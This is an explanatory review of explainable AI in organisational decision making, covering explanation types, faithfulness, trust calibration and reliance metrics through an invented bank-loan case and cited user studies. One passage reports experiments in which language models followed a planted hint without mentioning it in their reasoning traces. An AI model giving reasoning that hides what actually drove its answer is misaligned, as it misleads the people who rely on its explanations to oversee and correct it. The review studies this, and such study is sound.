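# How explanations of AI decisions affect trust, decision quality and use in organisations

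## What an explanation of an AI decision is and what it is expected to do

An explanation of an AI decision is information given with an AI system's output that is meant to show why the system produced it, or why someone should accept it. Banks, hospitals and courts use AI systems to recommend decisions that people then make, and many of these systems are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to make them understandable. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace its rise as an organised field to a 2016 programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, which made users' trust its central aim. More trust helps only if the AI deserves it, so researchers also ask whether explanations help people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and whether organisations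 that use it make better decisions as a result.

### One refusal, six explanations

In an invented example, a woman asks her bank for a loan. She earns £30,000 a year, owes £14,000, missed two payments in the past year and has held the same job for eight years. The bank's model gives her a risk score of 68 out of 100, and the software recommends refusal at 60 or above. A loan officer makes the final decision. If the officer sees only the word "refuse", the recommendation is unexplained.

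The bank could add a **feature attribution**, which scores how much each input pushed the output up or down. The average applicant scores 40. Her debt adds 14 points, her missed payments add 12, her income adds 7 and her steady job subtracts 5, so her score is 40 + 14 + 12 + 7 − 5 = 68. In general, the output is $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$, where $\phi_0$ is the starting value and $\phi_i$ is the amount that input $i$ adds or subtracts.

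*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a method that uses game theory to calculate how much each input contributes to a score. SHAP starts from the average score, reveals the applicant's facts one at a time and records how far the expected score moves at each step. The order can matter. Revealing the debt first might add 10 points, while revealing it after the missed payments might add 18. SHAP therefore averages each input's contribution over every possible order. With four inputs, there are 24 orders.

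The points are less objective than they look. Comparing her with the applicants the bank approved, instead of with the average applicant, may change every number even though she and the model stay the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind depends on a choice like this. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

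A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "If you had owed £6,000, and everything else had stayed the same, the recommendation would have been to approve." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form for people subject to automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though they think several different counterfactuals will often be more useful than the single nearest one, because people can change some facts about themselves and not others. The applicant can see from the counterfactual how much debt she would have to pay off, which the 14 points for debt do not show.

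An **example-based explanation** shows similar cases and their outcomes. For example, it might show that four of the five past borrowers closest to a loan applicant in income, debt and payment history defaulted. This gives a reason to accept a recommendation to refuse the loan, but it shows little about how the model reached that recommendation unless the model itself works by comparing cases.

The bank could also replace the complicated model with **a simple one whose rule is visible**: refuse anyone who missed more than one payment in the past year and owes more than 40 per cent of their income, and approve everyone else. The applicant meets both conditions, owing 47 per cent, so the rule refuses her and is itself the explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using such models wherever the stakes are high, and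 disputes that they must be less accurate. Rudin's main example is a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences. On data from one Florida county, it predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score used in US courts that needs more than 130 factors.

A language model can produce two more forms of explanation for its recommendation. A **rationale** is a written justification, such as "Existing debts are high for this income, and recent missed payments suggest difficulty with further borrowing." A **reasoning trace** is the step-by-step text that the model produces before or alongside its answer. Here the trace might show how the 47 per cent was calculated, compare eight years of steady work with two missed payments, discuss a smaller loan and end by recommending refusal.

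A confidence score, such as "Refuse, 80 per cent confident", estimates how likely the recommendation is to be right. It may help the officer decide whether to follow the advice, but unlike an explanation, it offers no input, case or rule to examine.

All six examples concern one applicant, but a bank can also explain the whole system, for instance by ranking the inputs that matter most across all applications. The visible rule explains both the individual decision and the system. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, makes a related distinction in *What goes into an explanation?*. Outcome-based explanations give the reasons for a particular decision, while process-based explanations show how the organisation designed, tested and governed the system. An officer could know how the bank tested its system without knowing why this applicant scored 68.

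### Faithful is different from convincing

All six explanations would sound sensible to a loan officer, but that is a weak test. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. If the score actually depended on the applicant's postcode, the rationale about debt would be plausible but unfaithful, and the officer could not tell by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation.

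An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Rudin describes a re-arrest model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so a second model could copy the first one's predictions fairly well with a rule based on race, which the first model never used. Rudin concludes that any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one could replace the original. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that an approximation always loses something, so they propose measuring degrees of faithfulness and asking where a method is faithful enough to use. They also want proof that the explanations from supposedly self-explaining models are faithful. This is easy to give for a two-line lending rule and much harder for a neural network.

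*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests a language model's explanations by inserting a new fact into the file, such as the applicant's home town, and checking whether the decision changes. A faithful explanation mentions the inserted fact if, and only if, that fact changed the decision. The score is the correlation, over many files, between whether the fact changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. The test covers only facts that somebody thought to insert.

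Language models' explanations of their own answers are not reliable enough to be accepted at face value. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models followed a hint planted in the question but did not mention it in their reasoning traces. Other experiments found that models kept producing reasoning long after the answer was fixed. Traces tend to be more faithful when the model needs the reasoning to get the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The conclusion also held for reasoning traces. Explanations and traces therefore carry some information about the model on average, but an officer handling a single case cannot assume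 that the explanation for that case is faithful.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit a language model's explanations of its own behaviour, partly because small changes in the input can alter that behaviour so much.

An unfaithful rationale may still be useful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that a fluent rationale can communicate a possible reason or suggest a hypothesis, but objects to treating it as evidence of what produced the decision.

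### Different people want different things from it

A loan officer wants to know whether to follow an AI system's recommendation. A developer wants to find faults in the model. Rudin cites a neural network for chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed in the image, which describes the equipment rather than the patient, and argues that even an imperfect explanation would have exposed this fault. The loan applicant may want to contest a refusal. If the bank has her income wrong, an explanation that names income shows her which record to challenge. Wachter and colleagues add that she may just want to know what to change before she applies again. An auditor needs a record to reconstruct the decision later, including which version of the model the bank used.

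Researchers have not always said which of these they wanted to achieve. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, found it often unclear how a given method was supposed to meet the needs of the people asking for explanations. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) sorted 58 papers by the needs they described. Sixteen described a need to understand the model in general, but only five described the loan officer's need, which is to judge whether a given prediction is reliable.

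An explanation that serves one of these people may not serve the others. The counterfactual about £6,000 of debt suits the applicant, but Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence an auditor would need to check for racial bias. The usefulness of heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the output, also varies by task. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies, found that benefits were less common when people had a task about the image itself than when they had a task about the AI.

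Jacovi and Goldberg describe an extreme case, an imaginary system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. They would not help a developer find a fault.

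### The expected chain

The case for giving explanations to decision-makers, such as officers in a bank, usually assumes a sequence of effects. The explanation helps the officer understand the AI. This understanding leads to calibrated trust, which means that the officer trusts the AI as much as its reliability warrants. Calibrated trust leads to appropriate reliance, which means that the officer follows the AI when it is right and keeps their own correct judgement when the AI is wrong. Decisions then improve, and the bank as a whole uses the system soundly.

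Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) write in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that many studies assume explanations raise trust, although the evidence for this is mixed. They also point out that an explanation can reveal a bad recommendation as well as support a good one. If the attribution shows 12 points for missed payments and the officer knows that the bank's own error caused them, the officer's trust in that recommendation should fall.

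Every link can break while the others hold.

| Link | How it could fail at the bank |
|---|---|
| Explanation to understanding | The officer reads "debt +14" as proof that debt causes default, when it describes only the model's arithmetic. |
| Understanding to calibrated trust | The officer knows exactly how the model counts debt but has no idea whether 14 points is too many. |
| Calibrated trust to appropriate reliance | The officer rightly doubts the refusal and signs it anyway, because overriding the software means writing a report. |
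| Appropriate reliance to better decisions | The officer overrules the AI's mistakes on ten small loans and misses one on a very large loan. |
| Better decisions to sound organisational use | Each file takes twice as long, and the queue of applicants grows. |

A good result late in the chain does not prove that the earlier steps worked. Users of the imaginary highlighting system make better decisions even though they misunderstand it completely. People can also rely sensibly on a system without an explanation if it has a good record. A study that measures only trust, or only accuracy, therefore leaves most of the chain untested. Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 107 experimental user studies with a similar sequence in mind, from the explanation through the user's perceptions and responses to the consequences.

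### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence in the coming sections comes from variants of one design. A participant reads a case, such as a loan file, and records a decision. The participant then sees the AI's recommendation, which comes with an explanation for a randomly chosen group of participants, and decides again. The researcher knows the correct answer for each case and includes some cases where the AI is wrong. If the AI were always right, the researcher could not tell participants who assess its advice from those who simply follow it.

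Recording an officer's decision before showing the AI's advice helps researchers tell influence from agreement. An officer who switches from "approve" to "refuse" after the AI advises refusal has shown reliance on it, while one who already meant to refuse has not. Some experiments skip the first decision and show the advice at once, which may be closer to how a busy office works but makes influence harder to identify.

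To isolate what an explanation adds, a study needs a group that sees the recommendation without the explanation. Comparing people who receive explained advice with people who have no AI mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the recommendation, which alone may account for the whole improvement. A group without AI is still useful because it shows whether the advice improved decisions.

Many of these experiments bear little resemblance to work in a bank. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2023), a review of AI-assisted decision making, lists tasks such as classifying shapes, pumping up balloons for profit and identifying the cross-section of a solid object, often with a mock-up in place of a working AI. With a mock-up, researchers can control exactly which advice is wrong, and they can easily recruit participants for tasks that need no expertise. But participants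 don't have to justify an override to a manager or face an applicant afterwards, so researchers can use this design to trace the effects of explanations as far as the quality of a single decision, but can learn little from it about effects on the organisation.

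## What trust calibration means and how it is measured

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in an AI system matches the system's reliability. Researchers have assessed it using questionnaires, how often people follow the system's advice, and the accuracy of final decisions. The same explanation can look helpful on one of these measures and harmful on another.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

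Much of the vocabulary comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that follows from trust. The paper links the two with a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. A loan officer might believe that the bank's model has a good record, feel comfortable depending on it, intend to follow its recommendation and then do so.

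People can rely on a machine too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Research on AI advice usually calls these errors over-reliance and under-reliance.

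A person trusts a system, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI trustworthy with respect to a particular "contract" if it can keep that contract, such as predicting loan defaults correctly or treating applicants of different races equally. A model can keep one of these contracts and break the other, so a loan officer's statement that they trust the model is incomplete until they say what they trust it to do. The paper defines trust for an individual user, and a team's trust may need a separate definition.

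Jacovi and colleagues also hold that trust exists only where the user sees a risk. By that standard, asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, which would rule out much of the evidence. When they sorted the datasets in a popular benchmark for explanations of language models, they found only two or three that involved both enough effort and enough at stake for trust to matter.

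Trust is **warranted** if the system's trustworthiness causes it. An officer may trust a model because its screens look professional. Good screens and good models often come from the same generous budget, so this trust may turn out to be well placed, but it would survive unchanged if the model got worse. Jacovi and colleagues therefore propose a test in three steps:

1. Measure people's trust in the model.
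2. Make the model better or worse, or replace it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

Trust is warranted to the extent that it changes with the model's real ability. Researchers can test this by varying that ability and measuring whether trust changes too. The test is demanding, since people need enough cases or feedback to notice the change. But it detects trust that is at the right level only by luck, which a simple comparison of trust and accuracy would miss. An explanation that raised trust equally in a good model and a sabotaged one would fail the test.

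Lowering trust in general is a poor way to prevent over-reliance because, as Visser and colleagues point out, a person who trusts a system less will rely on it less even when it is right. To avoid over-reliance without also rejecting good advice, the person has to recognise reasons for rejecting a particular recommendation. Visser and colleagues suggest treating distrust, in the sense of vigilance and suspicion, as a separate dimension from trust, so that a person could have high levels of both. The idea is plausible, but they acknowledge that few researchers have tested it. A single trust score could not show whether someone had high levels of both.

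### Why a trust score and behaviour can move apart

Lee and See write that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. Operators may trust a machine and still not use it because they have no time to engage it, or because the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. A loan officer who rates the bank's model highly may still overrule it on a farm loan because they grew up on a farm. A new colleague may follow the model despite rating it poorly, because they trust their own judgment even less.

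People usually fill in a trust questionnaire once, about the system as a whole, but they decide whether to rely on the system case by case. Two officers could both rate their trust in it at 5 out of 7 and follow it in entirely different cases.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.425 between how often participants followed an AI's advice and their scores on a questionnaire about trust and willingness to rely on it. The scores therefore accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Some of the remaining variation is surely measurement error. Participants who used the AI's explanations in their decisions tended to have higher scores, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to have lower ones. A high score may therefore partly reflect a habit of not checking, though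 the correlations don't prove this.

Trust ratings can also fall without much change in what people do. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that experiment, by Klingbeil and colleagues, reliance fell less than trust ratings did. In another of the studies, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, higher risk reduced stated trust in the AI more than it reduced reliance. Six studies are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that a bank could not treat falling trust ratings as proof that its officers had become more careful.

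None of the six ran a formal calibration analysis of the kind that Murphy and Winkler applied to weather forecasts in 1977. At the bank, a researcher would ask officers to estimate the probability that each recommendation is right, then check, for example, whether about 70 per cent of the recommendations they rated at about 70 per cent were right. A questionnaire rating can't replace this, because a score of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to a success rate.

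### Calibration over the whole system and case by case

Lee and See distinguish calibration, which is whether the level of trust matches the machine's capability, from **resolution**, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts a machine almost equally whether it performs well or badly. They add **specificity**, the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part or function. A loan officer with specific trust might rely on the model for car loans but not for business loans.

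A person can be perfectly calibrated over the whole system and have no resolution at all. Suppose that an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. An officer knows its record exactly and follows it in 80 cases, but picks those cases at random. On average, this happens:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Officer follows the advice | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Officer rejects the advice | 16 | 4 | 20 |
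| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The officer correctly believes that the AI is right in 80 of the 100 cases, and follows its advice 80 per cent of the time. But they follow good and bad advice at the same rate, so they make only 68 correct decisions, 64 by following good advice and 4 by rejecting bad advice. A colleague who rejected exactly the 20 wrong recommendations would also follow 80 per cent of the advice, but would get all 100 decisions right. A study that compared only the rate of following with the AI's accuracy would score both officers the same.

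The random officer would do better by giving up judgement altogether and following the AI every time, which yields 80 correct decisions. In general, if an AI is right with probability $p$ and a person follows a random share $q$ of its advice, the probability of a correct decision is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

With $p = 0.8$, this equals $0.2 + 0.6q$, so it rises as the person follows the advice more often. Rejecting advice helps only if the person can identify bad advice better than chance.

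Jacovi and colleagues point out that a model that is right only half the time on a question with two answers can be useful if its errors follow a pattern. For example, it might be right about 45 of 50 salaried applicants but only 5 of 50 self-employed ones. An officer who knows this can follow the model for salaried applicants, do the opposite for self-employed ones and make 90 correct decisions out of 100. For Jacovi and colleagues, trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its errors, rather than believing in its general performance.

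The two kinds of calibration require different information. Telling officers that a model is right 80 per cent of the time can correct a mistaken belief about its overall accuracy, but they still won't know which recommendations are wrong. People hope that explanations of individual recommendations will help officers identify the wrong ones.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers can measure appropriate reliance by counting how much correct AI advice people follow and how much incorrect advice they reject, but this count includes cases in which the person already agreed with the AI.

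Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, remove this problem by recording a first decision before the advice appears. They then count only cases in which either the person or the AI was right, but not both. **Relative AI reliance** is the share of initially wrong judgements that people correct when the AI is right:

$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases with person wrong at first, AI right, final decision right}}{\text{cases with person wrong at first, AI right}}$$

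**Relative self-reliance** is the share of initially right judgements that people keep when the AI is wrong:

$$\text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases with person right at first, AI wrong, final decision right}}{\text{cases with person right at first, AI wrong}}$$

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and neither is very informative alone. A person who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while one who always ignores it scores 0 and 1. When there are two possible answers, a person who switches to the AI's answer at random in a share $q$ of disagreements will on average score $q$ and $1-q$, which add up to 1. A total clearly above 1 is therefore a sign that people can tell good advice from bad.

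Schemmer and colleagues used the measures in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews. After classifying each one, they saw the AI's answer and could change their own. One group also saw a feature attribution that highlighted the words behind the AI's answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them.

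| | Without explanation | With feature attribution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust rating (out of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The explanation helped people correct their mistakes, but the trust ratings did not reflect this. The high self-reliance in the group without explanations is doubtful evidence that people could recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues interpret it that way. The two scores in that group add up to 1.01, almost exactly the total expected if people kept their own answer about 70 per cent of the time, whatever the AI advised.

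With explanations, the total rises to 1.08. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people were not simply following the AI more often, because self-reliance would then have fallen significantly. It fell by 2.4 points, whereas a general increase in switching would have cut it by about nine. The standard error is about three points in each group, so the result supports their interpretation but does not settle the question. They also set a stricter target, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone, but neither group met it.

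Other explanations have moved the two measures in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only feature attributions, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. The size of both effects is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from 0.3 to 32.9 per cent for the rise and from 1.0 to 24.6 per cent for the fall.

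### How accuracy can rise while self-reliance halves

A hypothetical set of 100 loan decisions illustrates how such a trade-off can affect results. The officer and the AI are both right in 50 cases, only the AI is right in 30, only the officer is right in 10, and both are wrong in the other 10. Alone, the officer would make 60 correct decisions and the AI would make 80. In this example, the officer always keeps their answer when the AI gives the same one.

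| Who is right at first | Cases | Right after unexplained advice | Right after explained advice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI | 30 | 21 | 27 |
| Only the officer | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **77** | **80** |

The explanation raises relative AI reliance from 70 to 90 per cent and accuracy from 77 to 80 per cent, but it halves relative self-reliance from 60 to 30 per cent. The officer and the AI together are exactly as accurate as the AI alone, so the officer's own knowledge brings no net gain in accuracy. An officer who always picked the right side when they and the AI disagreed would make 90 correct decisions.

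Whether the bank gains depends on what the errors cost. The explanation leads to six more corrections and three new mistakes. If each correction saves £3,000 in profit on a good loan and each new mistake is a £10,000 default, the bank gains £18,000 but loses £30,000, leaving it £12,000 worse off despite the higher accuracy.

The result also depends on how often each party is right when the other is wrong. Suppose that only the AI is right in 20 cases and only the officer in another 20, and that the officer responds to advice as before. Unexplained advice now leads to 76 correct decisions and explained advice to 74, so the explanation reduces accuracy even though its effect on behaviour is unchanged. The AI and the officer would each get 70 right alone, so both versions now achieve complementarity. Whether a study finds that an explanation improved accuracy, or that a team did better than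 either member alone, therefore depends partly on which AI the researcher paired with which people.

A single score can hide the difference between accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice down by type of input. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

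### Relying at the wrong rate or on the wrong cases

People may follow AI advice too often or too seldom, and they may follow it on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces contradictory conclusions about reliance to a definition that mixes these two problems. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, the result suggests they should rely on it more, but researchers often find that most of the errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests relying on it less.

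Their framework starts with the **reliance level**, the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree:

$$\gamma = \Pr[\text{final decision} = \text{AI's advice} \mid \text{AI's advice} \neq \text{person's own judgement}]$$

It then compares the person's actual results with those of an ideal decision-maker, using four quantities:

- $B$ is the person's actual average payoff, such as the share of correct decisions or the money earned.
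- $R_\varnothing$ is the payoff from always following whichever of the two, person or AI, is better on average.
- $R$ is the payoff of someone who weighs all the information in each case perfectly and chooses the side more likely to pay off.
- $R^m$ is the best payoff available to someone who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but who chooses the cases perfectly.

The difference $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$ is the most that combining the person and the AI could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two losses:

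$$\text{Reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta} \qquad\qquad \text{Discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

In the original 100 loans, the officer and the AI disagree on 40, and the officer should ideally follow the AI on 30 of those. When the advice comes without an explanation, the officer follows it on 25 of the 40, and it is right on 21 and wrong on 4. When the advice is explained, the officer follows it on 34, and it is right on 27 and wrong on 7.

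| | Unexplained advice | Explained advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Times the officer follows the AI in 40 disagreements | 25 | 34 |
| Actual correct decisions ($B$) | 77 | 80 |
| Most possible at that rate of following ($R^m$) | 85 | 86 |
| Most possible at any rate ($R$) | 90 | 90 |
| Reliance loss | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The officer relies on the AI too little without the explanation and too much with it. In both conditions, more of the loss comes from following the AI on the wrong cases than from following it too rarely or too often. Advising the officer to follow the AI less often would do little good unless they also learned which recommendations to reject.

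The discrimination loss is lower because an officer who accepts nearly everything has fewer choices left to get wrong, not because the officer has become better at telling cases apart. An officer who accepted everything would have no discrimination loss. The two measures from Schemmer and colleagues add up to 1.3 without the explanation and 1.2 with it, which suggests slightly worse discrimination. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, trying to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

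The figure of 90 is also generous, because it assumes each file contains enough information to settle the disagreement. Guo and colleagues calculate one estimate of $R$ this way and treat it as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and find the best response to each group. Their conclusions hold under both estimates.

This approach also judges decisions by what a person could have known. Suppose the model is right 95 per cent of the time on a certain kind of loan and the officer is right 60 per cent of the time. Following the model is then sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues would count that case as a good decision with a bad result, whereas Schemmer and colleagues would count it as over-reliance if the officer was right at first.

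Guo and colleagues re-analysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suggested that explanations had failed to improve results because people over-relied on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this worsened their results very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, and no type of explanation significantly reduced either loss. An explanation designed to adjust people's general level of trust would have addressed the smaller loss.

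The re-analysis of Lai and Tan's experiment, also on fake hotel reviews, found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone. Because of this design flaw, no explanation could have produced much complementarity. Surprisingly, people who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw heat maps over the text, although a single accuracy figure cannot identify individual errors. People who saw the figure probably compared it with their own confidence and deferred to the AI when they were unsure.

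In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a reliance level closer to the ideal than those who saw the AI's prediction immediately, but their discrimination loss was slightly higher. This is a problem for Schemmer and colleagues' measures, which require a first decision, because asking for one appears to change the behaviour being studied.

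Guo and colleagues' framework treats every decision as a choice between the person's answer and the AI's. It suits approving or refusing a loan better than setting the amount, because an officer who would lend £10,000 and sees the AI recommend £6,000 may settle on £8,000.

### What researchers measure now

Experimenters have not agreed on a common measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments published from 2018 to 2025 and selected 22 of the 729 results. They left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching to its answer, so their sample consists of the field's more careful studies.

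| What the study measured | Studies (of 22) |
|---|---:|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| How often people agreed with the AI | 8 |
| How often people switched their answer | 8 |
| Accuracy when the person first disagreed with the AI | 5 |

More studies measured over-reliance than under-reliance. If a study measured only over-reliance, an explanation that led people to reject all advice would look like a complete success. At least one study reported relative AI reliance without relative self-reliance, which leaves out the loss shown in the 100-loan example.

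Studies also define over-reliance differently. Ten of them took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts any wrong final decision after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, who exclude such cases. The other two used a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues, in which correcting a mistake after good advice counts as "beneficial over-reliance". For the 100 loans with explained advice, the traditional count gives an over-reliance rate of 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent, while Schemmer and colleagues' method gives 7 out of 10, or 70 per cent. Readers cannot safely compare rates between papers without checking the definitions.

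The studies' samples and designs also limit the findings. Twenty of the 22 studies tested lay people rather than experts in the task or in AI, and seven used a simulated AI. Most recorded participants' initial decisions before showing them the AI's advice, which a busy office may not do.

Raees and Papangelis found little work on generative AI, whose output often has no single correct answer. If a language model drafts a credit assessment with four sound points and one bad one, a loan officer may keep some of it and rewrite the rest, and there is no obvious way to score the result with either of Schemmer and colleagues' formulas. Raees and Papangelis also found little research on how reliance changes over time. Most experiments record a single session, but an officer may work with the same model for years, and the bank may update it several times in that period.

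## Whether explanations improve decisions on average

On average, explanations add very little to the accuracy of people who already have the AI's recommendation. Published results often look better because researchers don't always compare explained advice with unexplained advice. In the example of 100 loans, the officer makes 60 correct decisions alone, 77 with unexplained advice and 80 with explained advice, and the AI alone also makes 80. Explained advice therefore adds 20 correct decisions compared with the officer alone, but only 3 compared with unexplained advice and none compared with the AI alone.

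| Explained advice compared with | What the difference measures | Difference in correct decisions |
|---|---|---:|
| The officer without AI | The recommendation and the explanation together | +20 |
| The officer with an unexplained recommendation | The explanation alone | +3 |
| The better of the officer and the AI alone | Complementarity | 0 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise a gain of 20 correct decisions, although 17 of them come from the recommendation. Only the other 3 matter to a bank that already uses the model and is considering adding explanations. The officer and the AI together do no better than the AI alone, which also matters if the bank could legally automate the decision.

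### Experiments that lowered expectations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed early user studies that seemed to show that explanations help. In these studies, people given AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone, on tasks from medical diagnosis to predicting loan defaults. With one possible exception, the AI would have done better still by itself. People looking for fake hotel reviews, for example, scored 51.1 per cent alone and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0 per cent. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them spot its mistakes.

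Three sets of experiments tested the idea more strictly. The earliest paper, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. The formula used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants either saw the weight on each feature or did not. For ordinary apartments, every version gave the same predictions, so any difference in people's estimates had to come from the presentation.

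People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. Following it more closely would have helped, because on ordinary apartments people with a model did better than people without one but worse than the model itself.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an unusual, invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though the $350,000 figure was on their screens. The same happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told some participants on screen that the apartment was unusual, which essentially removed the disadvantage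 of seeing the weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people busy with the formula fail to notice that the apartment is unusual.

Their third experiment asked for an estimate before people saw the model, and calculated the **weight of advice**, which is how far people move from their own estimate towards the model's:

$$\text{Weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

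A loan officer who would lend £10,000, sees the AI recommend £6,000 and settles on £8,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice also did not differ meaningfully between the visible two-feature formula and the hidden eight-feature one.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, wanted a task on which people and the AI were closer in ability. Their 72 participants looked at eight facts about a person from 1994 US census data, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000. They practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more, earning five cents for each correct final answer and losing two for each wrong one. The participants' own predictions were right 65 per cent of the time and the AI's 75 per cent.

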